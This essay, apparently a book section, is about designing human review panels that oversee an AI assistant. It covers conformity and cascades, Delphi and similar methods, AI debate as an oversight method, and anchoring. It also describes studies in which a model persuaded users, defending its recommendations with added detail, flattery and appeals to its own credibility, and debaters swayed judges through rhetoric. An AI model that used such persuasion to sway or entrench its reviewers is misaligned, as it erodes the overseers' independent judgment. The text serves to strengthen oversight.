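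Handover notes preserve what a reviewer has learned, but they can also preserve the AI's influence on her. Suppose half of the shift each reviewer has built up by the end of her term goes into the written guide her successor follows, where it doesn't fade. With eight-week terms, each new reviewer starts with that half and adds about 2.8 points of her own. The end-of-term shift passes 5 points in the fourth term and climbs toward 5.7, which is worse than in the original model, where one reviewer never left.

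Handover notes are safer if they contain only facts. A successor who reads "The assistant gave the wrong unit in eleven reports last spring" knows what to check. Advice such as "Be suspicious of conclusions stated without qualification" gives her a standard that may have come from the assistant's own phrasing. To measure how the notes affect grading, the laboratory could have several new reviewers grade one batch of old reports before reading the notes and a similar batch afterwards, with half the group grading the batches in the opposite order. If the notes make the reviewers more lenient on reports with no factual errors, someone should reread the notes before the next handover.

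## Deliberation rules that protect a group from its own pressures

A laboratory that rotates its reviewers still has to combine their opinions into one decision, and a panel can do that badly even if none of its members has ever used an AI assistant. Suppose twelve reviewers meet to decide whether to accept reports that rely on read-across. The chair says she is inclined to accept them, the two people beside her agree, and the others nod because they want to finish the meeting. Deliberation rules set who speaks when, how much people learn about each other's opinions, and how the panel combines those opinions. Most of the evidence on such rules comes from psychology, forecasting and political science, so applying it to overseers is again an inference.

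### Conformity, cascades and polarisation

In 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched another in length. Many gave an obviously wrong answer at least once after hearing everyone else in the room give it. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, explains that people follow others either to avoid disapproval, in which case they may privately keep their own opinion, or because they take the others' answers as evidence. When Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated the experiment in 1955, people who answered anonymously still conformed, but much less than people who could see each other.

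Treating other people's answers as evidence can mislead a panel even if everyone reasons sensibly. Suppose eleven reviewers announce their verdicts in turn, and each one's private reading of a report is right 70% of the time. If the first two say "pass", the third should say "pass" even if her own reading was "fail", because she has two readings against one. The fourth learns nothing from the third's verdict, so he and everyone after him are in the same position. Economists call this an *information cascade*. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. On these assumptions, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time, compared with about 8% if all eleven write down their verdicts before anyone speaks.

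Discussion also tends to push people further in the direction they already leaned, which psychologists call *group polarisation*. In experiments, mock juries often agreed on punitive damages higher or lower than any juror had wanted beforehand. This happens partly because people who lean the same way mostly know arguments for the same side. If five reviewers each bring two different arguments for read-across and none against, everyone leaves the meeting with ten arguments for it.

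The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known account of such failures in 1972. He studied American foreign-policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, when President Kennedy's advisers approved a landing by Cuban exiles that failed within days. Janis blamed *groupthink*, in which members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop examining the plan. They keep their doubts to themselves, treat silence as agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the rest.

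The evidence for groupthink is weaker than its fame suggests. Janis also described some successes, but he chose his cases knowing how they had turned out, so they can't show how often equally close-knit groups decide well. Later experiments gave the theory only patchy support. The management researchers Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller argued that it was too deterministic and took too little account of the circumstances around a decision. Becker also considers case studies too anecdotal to show that groups are wise only when their members are independent.

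### How many independent judges a panel is worth

A laboratory can justify asking for separate written verdicts without relying on Janis. Averaging several judgments helps because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose each of *n* judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges correlate at *r*. The variance of the panel's average error is

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

For *m* fully independent judges it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the panel's effective number of judges:

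*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

| Judges on the panel | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Twelve judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide less information than two independent judges. Adding more people hardly helps, because the effective number of independent judges can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, and here that limit is two. Three independent judges would therefore be better than a hundred with this correlation.

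A laboratory could estimate *r* by planting errors in reports and checking whether its reviewers miss the same ones. Agreement on ordinary reports would not be enough, because reviewers also agree when they are all correct. The correlation may come from conversation, similar training, a shared assistant, or errors that are hard for anyone to spot. Deliberation rules can reduce only the part that comes from conversation.

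### Delphi, the nominal group technique and IDEA

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND, an American research institute, in the 1950s. Suppose a laboratory uses it to estimate how often read-across misses kidney damage. Each expert privately sends an estimate to a coordinator. The coordinator sends everyone the median and spread, often with the experts' unsigned reasons, and asks them to answer again. After two to four rounds, the coordinator takes the median of the final answers. The experts don't meet, and they never learn who gave which answer.

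The nominal group technique, which André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed, brings everyone into one room but restricts when they can talk. People first write down their ideas in silence. They then take turns reading out one idea at a time while someone lists them on a board, so everyone knows who proposed each idea. Nobody may argue until the list is complete, when the group discusses each item to make sure everyone understands it. Each person then ranks or scores the items in secret, and the chair adds up the results.

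In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each person first researches the question alone and writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies in that range. Everyone then sees the group's anonymous answers, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the evidence and of what the question means. The group doesn't have to agree; each person makes a second private estimate, and the coordinator combines these, usually by averaging.

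The coordinator first widens or narrows the ranges to the same confidence level so they can be compared. For example, a toxicologist might guess that read-across misses kidney damage 12% of the time and be 60% confident that the figure lies between 6% and 24%. To convert this to an 80% range, the coordinator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives 4% to 28%.

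Delphi has the longest record of controlled comparisons. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments around 2000 and found that Delphi groups beat a simple average of separate answers in twelve studies and lost in two, and beat ordinary discussion groups in five and lost in one, with a few ties. But in a 1973 experiment by David Gustafson and colleagues, small groups that estimated, talked and estimated again did best, and groups that exchanged only written feedback did worst. Becker points out that people who worked alone in that experiment answered only once, so practice may explain some of the groups' advantage over them.

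In 1974 Van de Ven and Delbecq compared 60 groups of seven people. Nominal and Delphi groups came up with far more ideas than groups that simply talked. This finding is useful if a laboratory wants a list of ways an AI system might fail, but it is weak evidence that either procedure would give better verdicts.

Researchers tried IDEA with 76 people in eight groups, who predicted 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. Pooled answers almost always beat individual ones, and judgments generally improved in the second round. Every group held a discussion, so the trial couldn't separate the benefit of discussion from that of reconsidering an answer.

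### When other people's answers help

Experiments on social influence seem to contradict each other. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of twelve and answered each question five times, earning money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds they saw the others' answers, the average answer, or nothing.

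Students who saw other people's answers moved closer together, but their combined answer did not become significantly more accurate. The truth more often ended up near the edge of a group's range or outside it, although the students became more confident. Lorenz and colleagues explain the statistics with an identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − diversity.

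Diversity here is the variance of the answers. Suppose three reviewers estimate how many of a system's answers contain a dangerous error, and the correct number is 100. They first guess 70, 100 and 160. After seeing each other's guesses, they change their own to 105, 110 and 115. The average is 110 both times, so its squared error stays at 100. The average squared error of individuals falls from 1,500 to about 117, while diversity falls from 1,400 to about 17. Two of the three reviewers have improved, but the panel's average is no more accurate, and the range of guesses no longer includes the correct number. A later reanalysis by Farrell found that the Zurich students' individual errors had also fallen.

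Becker describes a larger experiment, first published with colleagues in 2017, in which 1,360 people answered estimation questions online. Some worked alone, and others were in networks of forty and saw the average answer of the people connected to them. In networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the spread of answers shrank by 43%, but the error of the group's average fell by 10%. People whose first answers were more accurate changed them less, so they pulled the others toward the truth. Becker thinks the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement like this.

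In the other networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else. The error of the group's average answer fell by 43% when that person's first answer pulled the group toward the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away from it.

Someone who talks a lot can have the same effect in an ordinary meeting. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) put 4,000 people into groups of twenty. Half the groups discussed a question in a chatroom, while the other half exchanged only numbers, much as in Delphi. They expected the outcome of a discussion to depend on how many people's first guesses were on the same side of the group's average as the truth. For example, if five people guess 50, 60, 70, 80 and 240, their average is 100. If the truth is 75, four of the five would pull the average in the right direction, but if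 it is 130, only one would.

Discussion improved the average in 69% of groups when most people started on the right side, but in only 40% when most started on the wrong side. Which side most people started on made little difference in groups that exchanged numbers. However, only 45% of those groups improved, so this experiment doesn't support Delphi over separate answers. Talkative people were barely more accurate than quiet ones, and discussion was more likely to help if the most talkative person had started on the right side. A laboratory can't know in advance which side is right, so it makes sense for the chair to give everyone similar speaking time.

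Equal influence isn't always best. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. When some first answers were extremely high, groups where a few people had more influence did better than groups with equal influence. Extreme answers distort a simple average, whereas a randomly chosen leader will probably have a more typical answer. A laboratory could get similar protection by taking the median.

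The most encouraging result for discussion comes from an event in Buenos Aires, where Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked an audience of 5,180 people eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with a minute to agree on each answer, and everyone privately answered all eight again. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. On the questions that groups had not discussed, second answers were less than 3% better, so answering again explained little of the gain. This makes discussion a likelier cause of the improvement in the reef trial too.

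Discussion made answers more alike within groups but more different between them, and combining answers from different groups worked particularly well. In a follow-up, Navajas and colleagues asked 100 students how their groups had reached agreement, and the students mostly said they had shared arguments and reasoned together. The Zurich students could see numbers but couldn't ask anyone for a reason. A panel of twelve would therefore probably do better as three separate groups of four than as one group. But all these experiments used questions with known answers, and a reviewer deciding how much risk to accept in drinking water can't check that decision against a measurement.

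### Discussing values

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) studied political opinions, which can't be checked against a known correct answer. They brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities to discuss same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and climate change. Groups in mostly liberal Boulder moved further left on all three issues, while groups in mostly conservative Colorado Springs moved further right. Members of each group also became more alike in their views. These changes appeared in what people wrote anonymously afterwards, so people were not just going along with the group in public.

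The political scientist James Fishkin has had nearly opposite results with *deliberative polls*. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, and put them into small mixed groups with moderators. The groups prepare questions for experts who disagree. At the end, participants fill out another survey instead of voting, according to Democracy Journal.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a poll in which more than 500 American voters met for a long weekend. Democrats and Republicans moved closer on 22 of the 26 most divisive proposals, 19 of them by a statistically significant amount, according to Colorado Politics (2026). For example, Democrats' support for a government-funded bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21% after they considered the cost.

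In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined 2,601 cases from 21 deliberative polls, each case being one group's discussion of one issue. They found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become more uniform or more extreme, or to adopt the views of their male, richer or better-educated members. Siu similarly argues that a well-structured discussion keeps differences in skill and status from giving some members more influence than others.

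Several differences between the two designs could explain the results. The Colorado groups were like-minded, so members mostly heard new arguments for what they already believed. They also tried to reach a common position, without the briefing and moderators that Fishkin uses. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä helped to separate these causes with an experiment in Finland. They gave like-minded groups moderators, discussion rules and background information about immigration, and the groups did not become more extreme. Good procedure may therefore make up for some lack of variety. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) also links changes of opinion in deliberation to well-reasoned arguments, though this is only an association.

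Reviewers who have worked together for years with the same assistant are probably more like the people of Boulder than a random sample of the public. The laboratory could add people from outside, have someone prepare the best case for each side, and collect private verdicts without asking for agreement. Whoever prepares those cases would have a lot of influence. Moderation also does not prove better judgment, because on some moral questions the extreme position may be right.

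### Devil's advocates, secret votes and sequestration

Janis recommended appointing a *devil's advocate*, someone who argues against a plan whatever they really think of it. In experiments by David Schweiger and colleagues in the 1980s, groups with an assigned critic made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although members of the consensus groups were happier. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues later compared assigned critics with people who really disagreed. Real dissenters led others to think more widely, while an assigned critic could prompt people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

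If panel members write down their verdicts before the discussion, the chair can find a real dissenter and ask her to speak early. An assigned critic is more useful when everyone agrees, since nobody else will argue the other side. The laboratory should rotate the role, or colleagues will soon learn to ignore the person who always objects.

Secret votes protect a junior reviewer who disagrees with the chair. They work best before the discussion, because by the end people may really have changed their minds, as the Coloradans did. Voting may also make further discussion unnecessary. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that when people judged debates between AI systems, combining the judges' votes gave the largest gains and talking afterwards added nothing.

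If members were fully anonymous, no one could audit them individually or ask for their reasons. The coordinator can instead keep the names but hide them from the other members. The laboratory should also save each person's verdict from before the discussion, because a record of only the panel's final decision would hide one reviewer's drift behind her colleagues' votes.

Courts sometimes *sequester* a jury by housing jurors in a hotel during the trial, away from the news and anyone who might influence them. The jury in O. J. Simpson's murder trial spent about 265 days this way. Sequestration blocks new outside influence, but it can't remove what jurors read before the trial or stop them from pressuring each other. It may even increase that pressure, because they have nobody else to talk to. Sunstein (2009) argues that separation helps like-minded groups become extreme, since members can dismiss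 what outsiders think and nothing interrupts the process. A laboratory could reasonably ask a panel not to discuss a case with others for an afternoon, but isolating it for months would risk making its members more extreme, as happened to the discussion groups in Boulder.

### Errors that independent people share

One question in Zurich was the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, which is 734 kilometres. The students' median estimate before they saw anyone else's answer was 300. Most of them guessed far too low even though they had not influenced each other, and neither a secret vote nor a Delphi round could have revealed the error.

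Suppose a shared bias raises every reviewer's estimate of a report's quality by 10 points, and their other errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The average for a panel of twelve has a standard deviation of 12/√12, or about 3.5 points, but it is still centred 10 points too high. Adding more reviewers reduces the random error but not the bias. Because drift that affects all the reviewers equally doesn't cause them to disagree, the laboratory would have to detect it in some other way, for example with planted errors or a first snapshot.

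## Deliberation rules when AI supplies the arguments

The rules for ordinary panels are designed for members who know roughly as much as each other and eventually get tired. An AI assistant can answer every objection in seconds, at any length, and may even be the system whose work the panel is judging. A laboratory can have its overseers commit to a verdict before they see the AI's, have two AIs argue against each other, or restrict how an AI may address the panel. It can also have an AI draft a position that everyone might accept.

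### Giving a verdict before seeing the AI's

*Anchoring* is the tendency for a final judgment to stay close to an answer that someone saw early on. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured it among pathology experts with a score for how far people move toward advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer).

An expert who first estimates 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.51, and anchoring was stronger under time pressure.

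A verdict-first rule hides the AI's answer until the reviewer has written down her own. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes one for accountants, who would record a conclusion, the evidence behind it and their confidence before seeing any AI output. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or just make accountants stick to a wrong first answer.

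The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* suggests that the rule is weak protection by itself. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they first gave probabilities for the two answers. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and revised their probabilities. After about twenty minutes of online research without AI, they revised them again. Half also got a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

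The list didn't help. People who had it got 73% of answers right and the others got 74%, while GPT-4 alone got 75%. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. One participant who found nothing that contradicted the model wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Everyone had recorded a verdict first, so that step doesn't prevent deference. It may still have reduced deference, but no group skipped the step, so there is no way to tell.

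In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), seventy American doctors worked on written cases with a version of GPT-4 and saw its opinion either from the start or after writing their own. They scored 85% with the AI first and 82% with it second, not a significant difference. Doctors without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did better by about 9 points. But the AI alone scored 87%, so moving toward its opinion mostly helped, and the trial provides little evidence about an assistant that is often wrong.

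The trial's transcripts suggested that the doctors also influenced the AI. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system, and its analysis appeared to follow them even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently. A laboratory should therefore hide the reviewer's verdict from the assistant too, or she may mistake a repetition of her own view for a second opinion. That apparent agreement could make her much more confident. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people chose a diagnosis and then saw an AI's recommendation. Agreement raised their confidence from 4.46 to 5.42 on a seven-point scale, while disagreement lowered it only from 4.42 to 4.34.

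Reviewers should also be able to answer "I can't judge this" in their first verdict. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying people for correct answers raised the rate with advice only to 7%. If a reviewer sees the AI's remarks before she answers, the laboratory may never learn that she couldn't judge the question.

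Even a strictly enforced rule protects only the case at hand. In the experiment with sad and happy faces, people's answers drifted toward the network's bias even when they answered before seeing its response. Similarly, by her two-hundredth report, the reviewer has already read an AI's remarks on 199 others, which may influence her judgment before she sees its remarks on this one.

### Two AIs or one

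In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an answer the experimenter assigned. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

Early results depended on what the judge could see. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured relevant evidence. In 2024, Khan and colleagues also found that debate helped, and that more persuasive debaters helped further. But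 Kenton and colleagues, who used AI judges, found that debate had no consistent advantage over answering directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

In two newer experiments, researchers chose judges who started with different beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Carro and colleagues used little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

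| Experiment | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate helped in both, although 57.6% is not far above chance. Rahman and colleagues' judges had also recorded a verdict first. When a single adviser argued against a correct first verdict, the judges abandoned it about half the time. Judges with mainstream beliefs abandoned about 13% of their correct first verdicts after a debate and about 36% after hearing a single adviser, counting both sessions in which the adviser was right and sessions in which it was wrong.

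Beating an adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak test of debate, because most assistants are right much more often. *Confirmation bias* notes that no public test with human judges seemed to have shown any oversight method beating a leading model that just gives its preferred answer. In its preliminary experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about similar problems, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. The arguments seemed to help when the model's own answer was wrong, but this result came from an exploratory analysis.

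Debate can also reward style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests in four games in which debate did better than other oversight methods, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

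### Why debate protects facts better than values

If one debater misstates a dose, the other can win by pointing this out, and the reviewer can check the cited study. But a dispute about how much risk to accept in order to spare animals may contain no false statement to expose.

Suppose the reviewer rates the risk to people from accepting read-across at 4 and the animal suffering it avoids at 6. She gives the risk 70% of the weight, so she compares 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 with 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 and rejects the practice. In the debate, one side shows that the risk should be rated 3. This lowers its weighted score to 2.1, which is still above 1.8, so she still rejects read-across. But that side also describes the animals' pain at length, and she lowers the weight on risk to 60%. She now compares 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 with 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and accepts read-across. If that side had given a false figure, the opponent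 could have corrected it, but the opponent has no way to show that 60% is the wrong weight.

The opponent can describe sick people just as vividly, which may balance the effect. This works only if both sides are equally good at it, and only for considerations that one of them raises. Two copies of the same model may both treat the question as a trade-off between harms and never mention that the people drinking the water didn't agree to the risk. Debaters also gain nothing by raising a point that helps neither side.

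A debate could also influence how judges answer other questions. Carro and colleagues tested some judges on a different question about the same topic after a debate, and 58.4% answered correctly, compared with 50.6% beforehand. The rise could be due to chance. Such carry-over would be welcome if it corrected a general factual misunderstanding. But if a debate about kidney damage changed how a reviewer weighed animals against people in every later report, a laboratory would want to know.

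### Checking outside the chat

Questioning an AI to test its answer gives it more chances to persuade. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers, who included Kate Kellogg of MIT and Steven Randazzo of Harvard, logged 4,339 prompts and reported their findings in the paper *GenAI as a Power Persuader*.

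When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically defended it with more statistics and supporting detail. If they persisted, it apologised, praised them and promised greater care, but kept its conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. A reviewer could easily mistake the added detail for the result of a fresh check.

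Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objected that the model dated from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. A business student might also defend a recommendation that a professor doubted. His objection weakens any claim that the AI persuaded people of something false. It matters less to an overseer, because arguing with the model would be a poor test of its answer even if the answer were right.

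Kellogg and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat and using separate AI systems as critics. A reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* of older conversations between people and a model about factual questions gives weak support for talking less. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, but they may have talked longer about harder questions.

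A laboratory can also remove the argument and keep the evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with people who checked sentences written by the company's Gemini model. An AI fact-checker with access to web search was right 87.7% of the time overall, but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences (of 1,918) where it was least confident. People were better on those, so the researchers gave them that part of the work and tried different kinds of help:

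- With no help, people were right about 69% of the time.
- With search results and quotations only, this rose to 73%. They did better when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong.
- With the AI's reasoning and verdict as well, they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, so there was no clear overall gain.
- With a single exchange of opposing arguments, they did about as well as with no help.

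Accuracy reached 91.3% when the researchers used the AI's verdict on the sentences where it was confident and the majority verdict of people given quotations on the rest. They call this *complementarity*, a combination that does better than either people or AI alone. But after the participants had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full version with reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A laboratory would have to repeat such tests as its reviewers gained experience.

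Rules can also discourage reviewers from rejecting an AI's answer by making rejection more work than acceptance. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When people had to correct any error they flagged, they accepted more wrong figures. A reviewer who must write a page to reject the AI's view, but can accept it with a click, has the same incentive to accept. The laboratory could require a short reason for either decision. It could also put a few sceptics on the panel, since participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

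### An AI that drafts the agreement

Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is an AI mediator. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statement. Members then criticise this statement, and the system writes a revised one.

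The research involved 5,734 people. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views tended to move closer together. The successful statements included minority criticisms while following the majority's position, and the results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly that resembled the British population.

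We can't tell from the members' preference for the AI's draft over a human's whether they discovered that they agreed or the draft persuaded them. A good draft can show people that their positions were closer than they thought. But the system chooses statements for predicted approval, and people may approve of a statement because it is well written or because it leaves out whatever divides them.

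A laboratory could test this by having the mediator write two drafts with equal predicted approval and giving each to a randomly chosen half of a large panel. Suppose one draft puts the share of kidney damage cases that read-across may miss at 4%, and the other puts it at 8%. If the two halves then average 5% and 7%, half the gap between the drafts has carried over into the panel's estimates. If both halves average the same figure, real common ground is a more plausible explanation.

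Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had AI systems settle their own disagreements. Two AIs with different answers look for the *crux*, the claim on which the dispute depends, and either may change its answer. On expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. But the method assumes that the AIs argue honestly. If both settle on the wrong answer, the judge will probably accept it, and an overseer no longer has their disagreement as a possible warning.

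### Are people accurate about their own values?

Jain and colleagues expect people will have to stay involved even if AI becomes better at every kind of checking. They argue that human values keep changing, and that questions about human preferences form a "slice" on which people are by definition more accurate than AI. On this view, an AI may be good at predicting what people want in familiar situations but will have to ask them about new ones.

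A critic replied that people aren't consistent enough for this. Their conclusions depend on what they have read and how the arguments are framed, and it isn't obvious that slow reflection represents a person better than a quick reaction. The critic would rather have AI learn a notion of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement. A sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee would decide without convening one, which might be safer because there would be no deliberation for anyone to manipulate.

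The researchers conceded that "accurate" was misleading. They meant that a value isn't a human value unless people hold it, so people remain the source of information about their values even when that information is hard to extract. They also asked how anyone would know the predicted committee was right without consulting real people.

I think the critic is right about consistency, as the reversals in the kidney study suggest. But a predicted committee's errors, like those of a frozen model of an overseer, are hardest to detect on unfamiliar cases. Neither side's argument is a reason to automatically prefer the panel's last answer to its first. If people are the source of information about values, what happened to them before they answered matters.

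### A protocol for nine reviewers

Suppose a panel of nine has to decide whether to accept the solvent report's use of read-across. A coordinator could combine the rules like this:

1. The coordinator separates the factual question (how often does read-across miss kidney damage in such solvents?) from the value question (what miss rate is acceptable, given the animals it spares?).
2. Each reviewer privately answers both, with reasons, before seeing any AI remarks on the report. "I can't judge" is an acceptable answer to the factual question. No colleague or AI sees these answers.
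3. The assistant supplies sources and quotations without conclusions, and reviewers check them outside the chat.
4. Six reviewers, chosen at random for each case, also read a short written debate between two AIs on the factual question. Three of the six read the speeches in the opposite order.
5. All nine privately answer both questions again.
6. They discuss the acceptable rate in three groups of three, with no AI present. Each group includes one person who has not read the debate.
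7. They give final answers privately, and the coordinator takes the median of each.

The panel accepts the report if the estimated miss rate is no higher than the acceptable one. Suppose the medians come out as follows:

| Answers used | Estimated miss rate | Acceptable miss rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers to both questions | 9% | 5% | Reject |
| Final answers to both questions | 7% | 8% | Accept |
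| Final estimate, first acceptable rate | 7% | 5% | Reject |

The new evidence lowered the estimate, but the panel would still have rejected the report if the reviewers' values hadn't changed. The coordinator should therefore hold the decision briefly and ask for reasons the reviewers would have accepted at the start. If the estimate alone had changed, an outside toxicologist could check the new evidence and the decision could go ahead.

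The three reviewers who skip the debate act as a small reference group. The laboratory can learn almost nothing from one case, but over fifty cases it can compare 300 answers from people who read a debate with 150 from people who didn't. It uses the answers from step 5 because the groups mix afterwards. If 14% of verdicts changed through noise alone, the difference between the two groups' rates of change would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the laboratory would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 10 points.

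The median gives some protection against a manipulative argument, because five of the nine have to move before the median can pass beyond everyone's original range, and only six read the debate. If the argument sways each reader independently with a probability of 20%, the chance that it sways at least five is about 0.16%, but that chance rises to 20% if it sways either all of them or none. Discussion can also expose the other three to the argument.

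The assistant still chooses which sources to quote, and both debaters may overlook the same study. The coordinator also has a lot of influence because the factual question contains a value judgment about how much change in a kidney counts as damage. By the hundredth case, each reviewer will have read about 67 AI debates. The protocol treats reviewers' first answers as uninfluenced, but the earlier debates may already have changed the reviewers.
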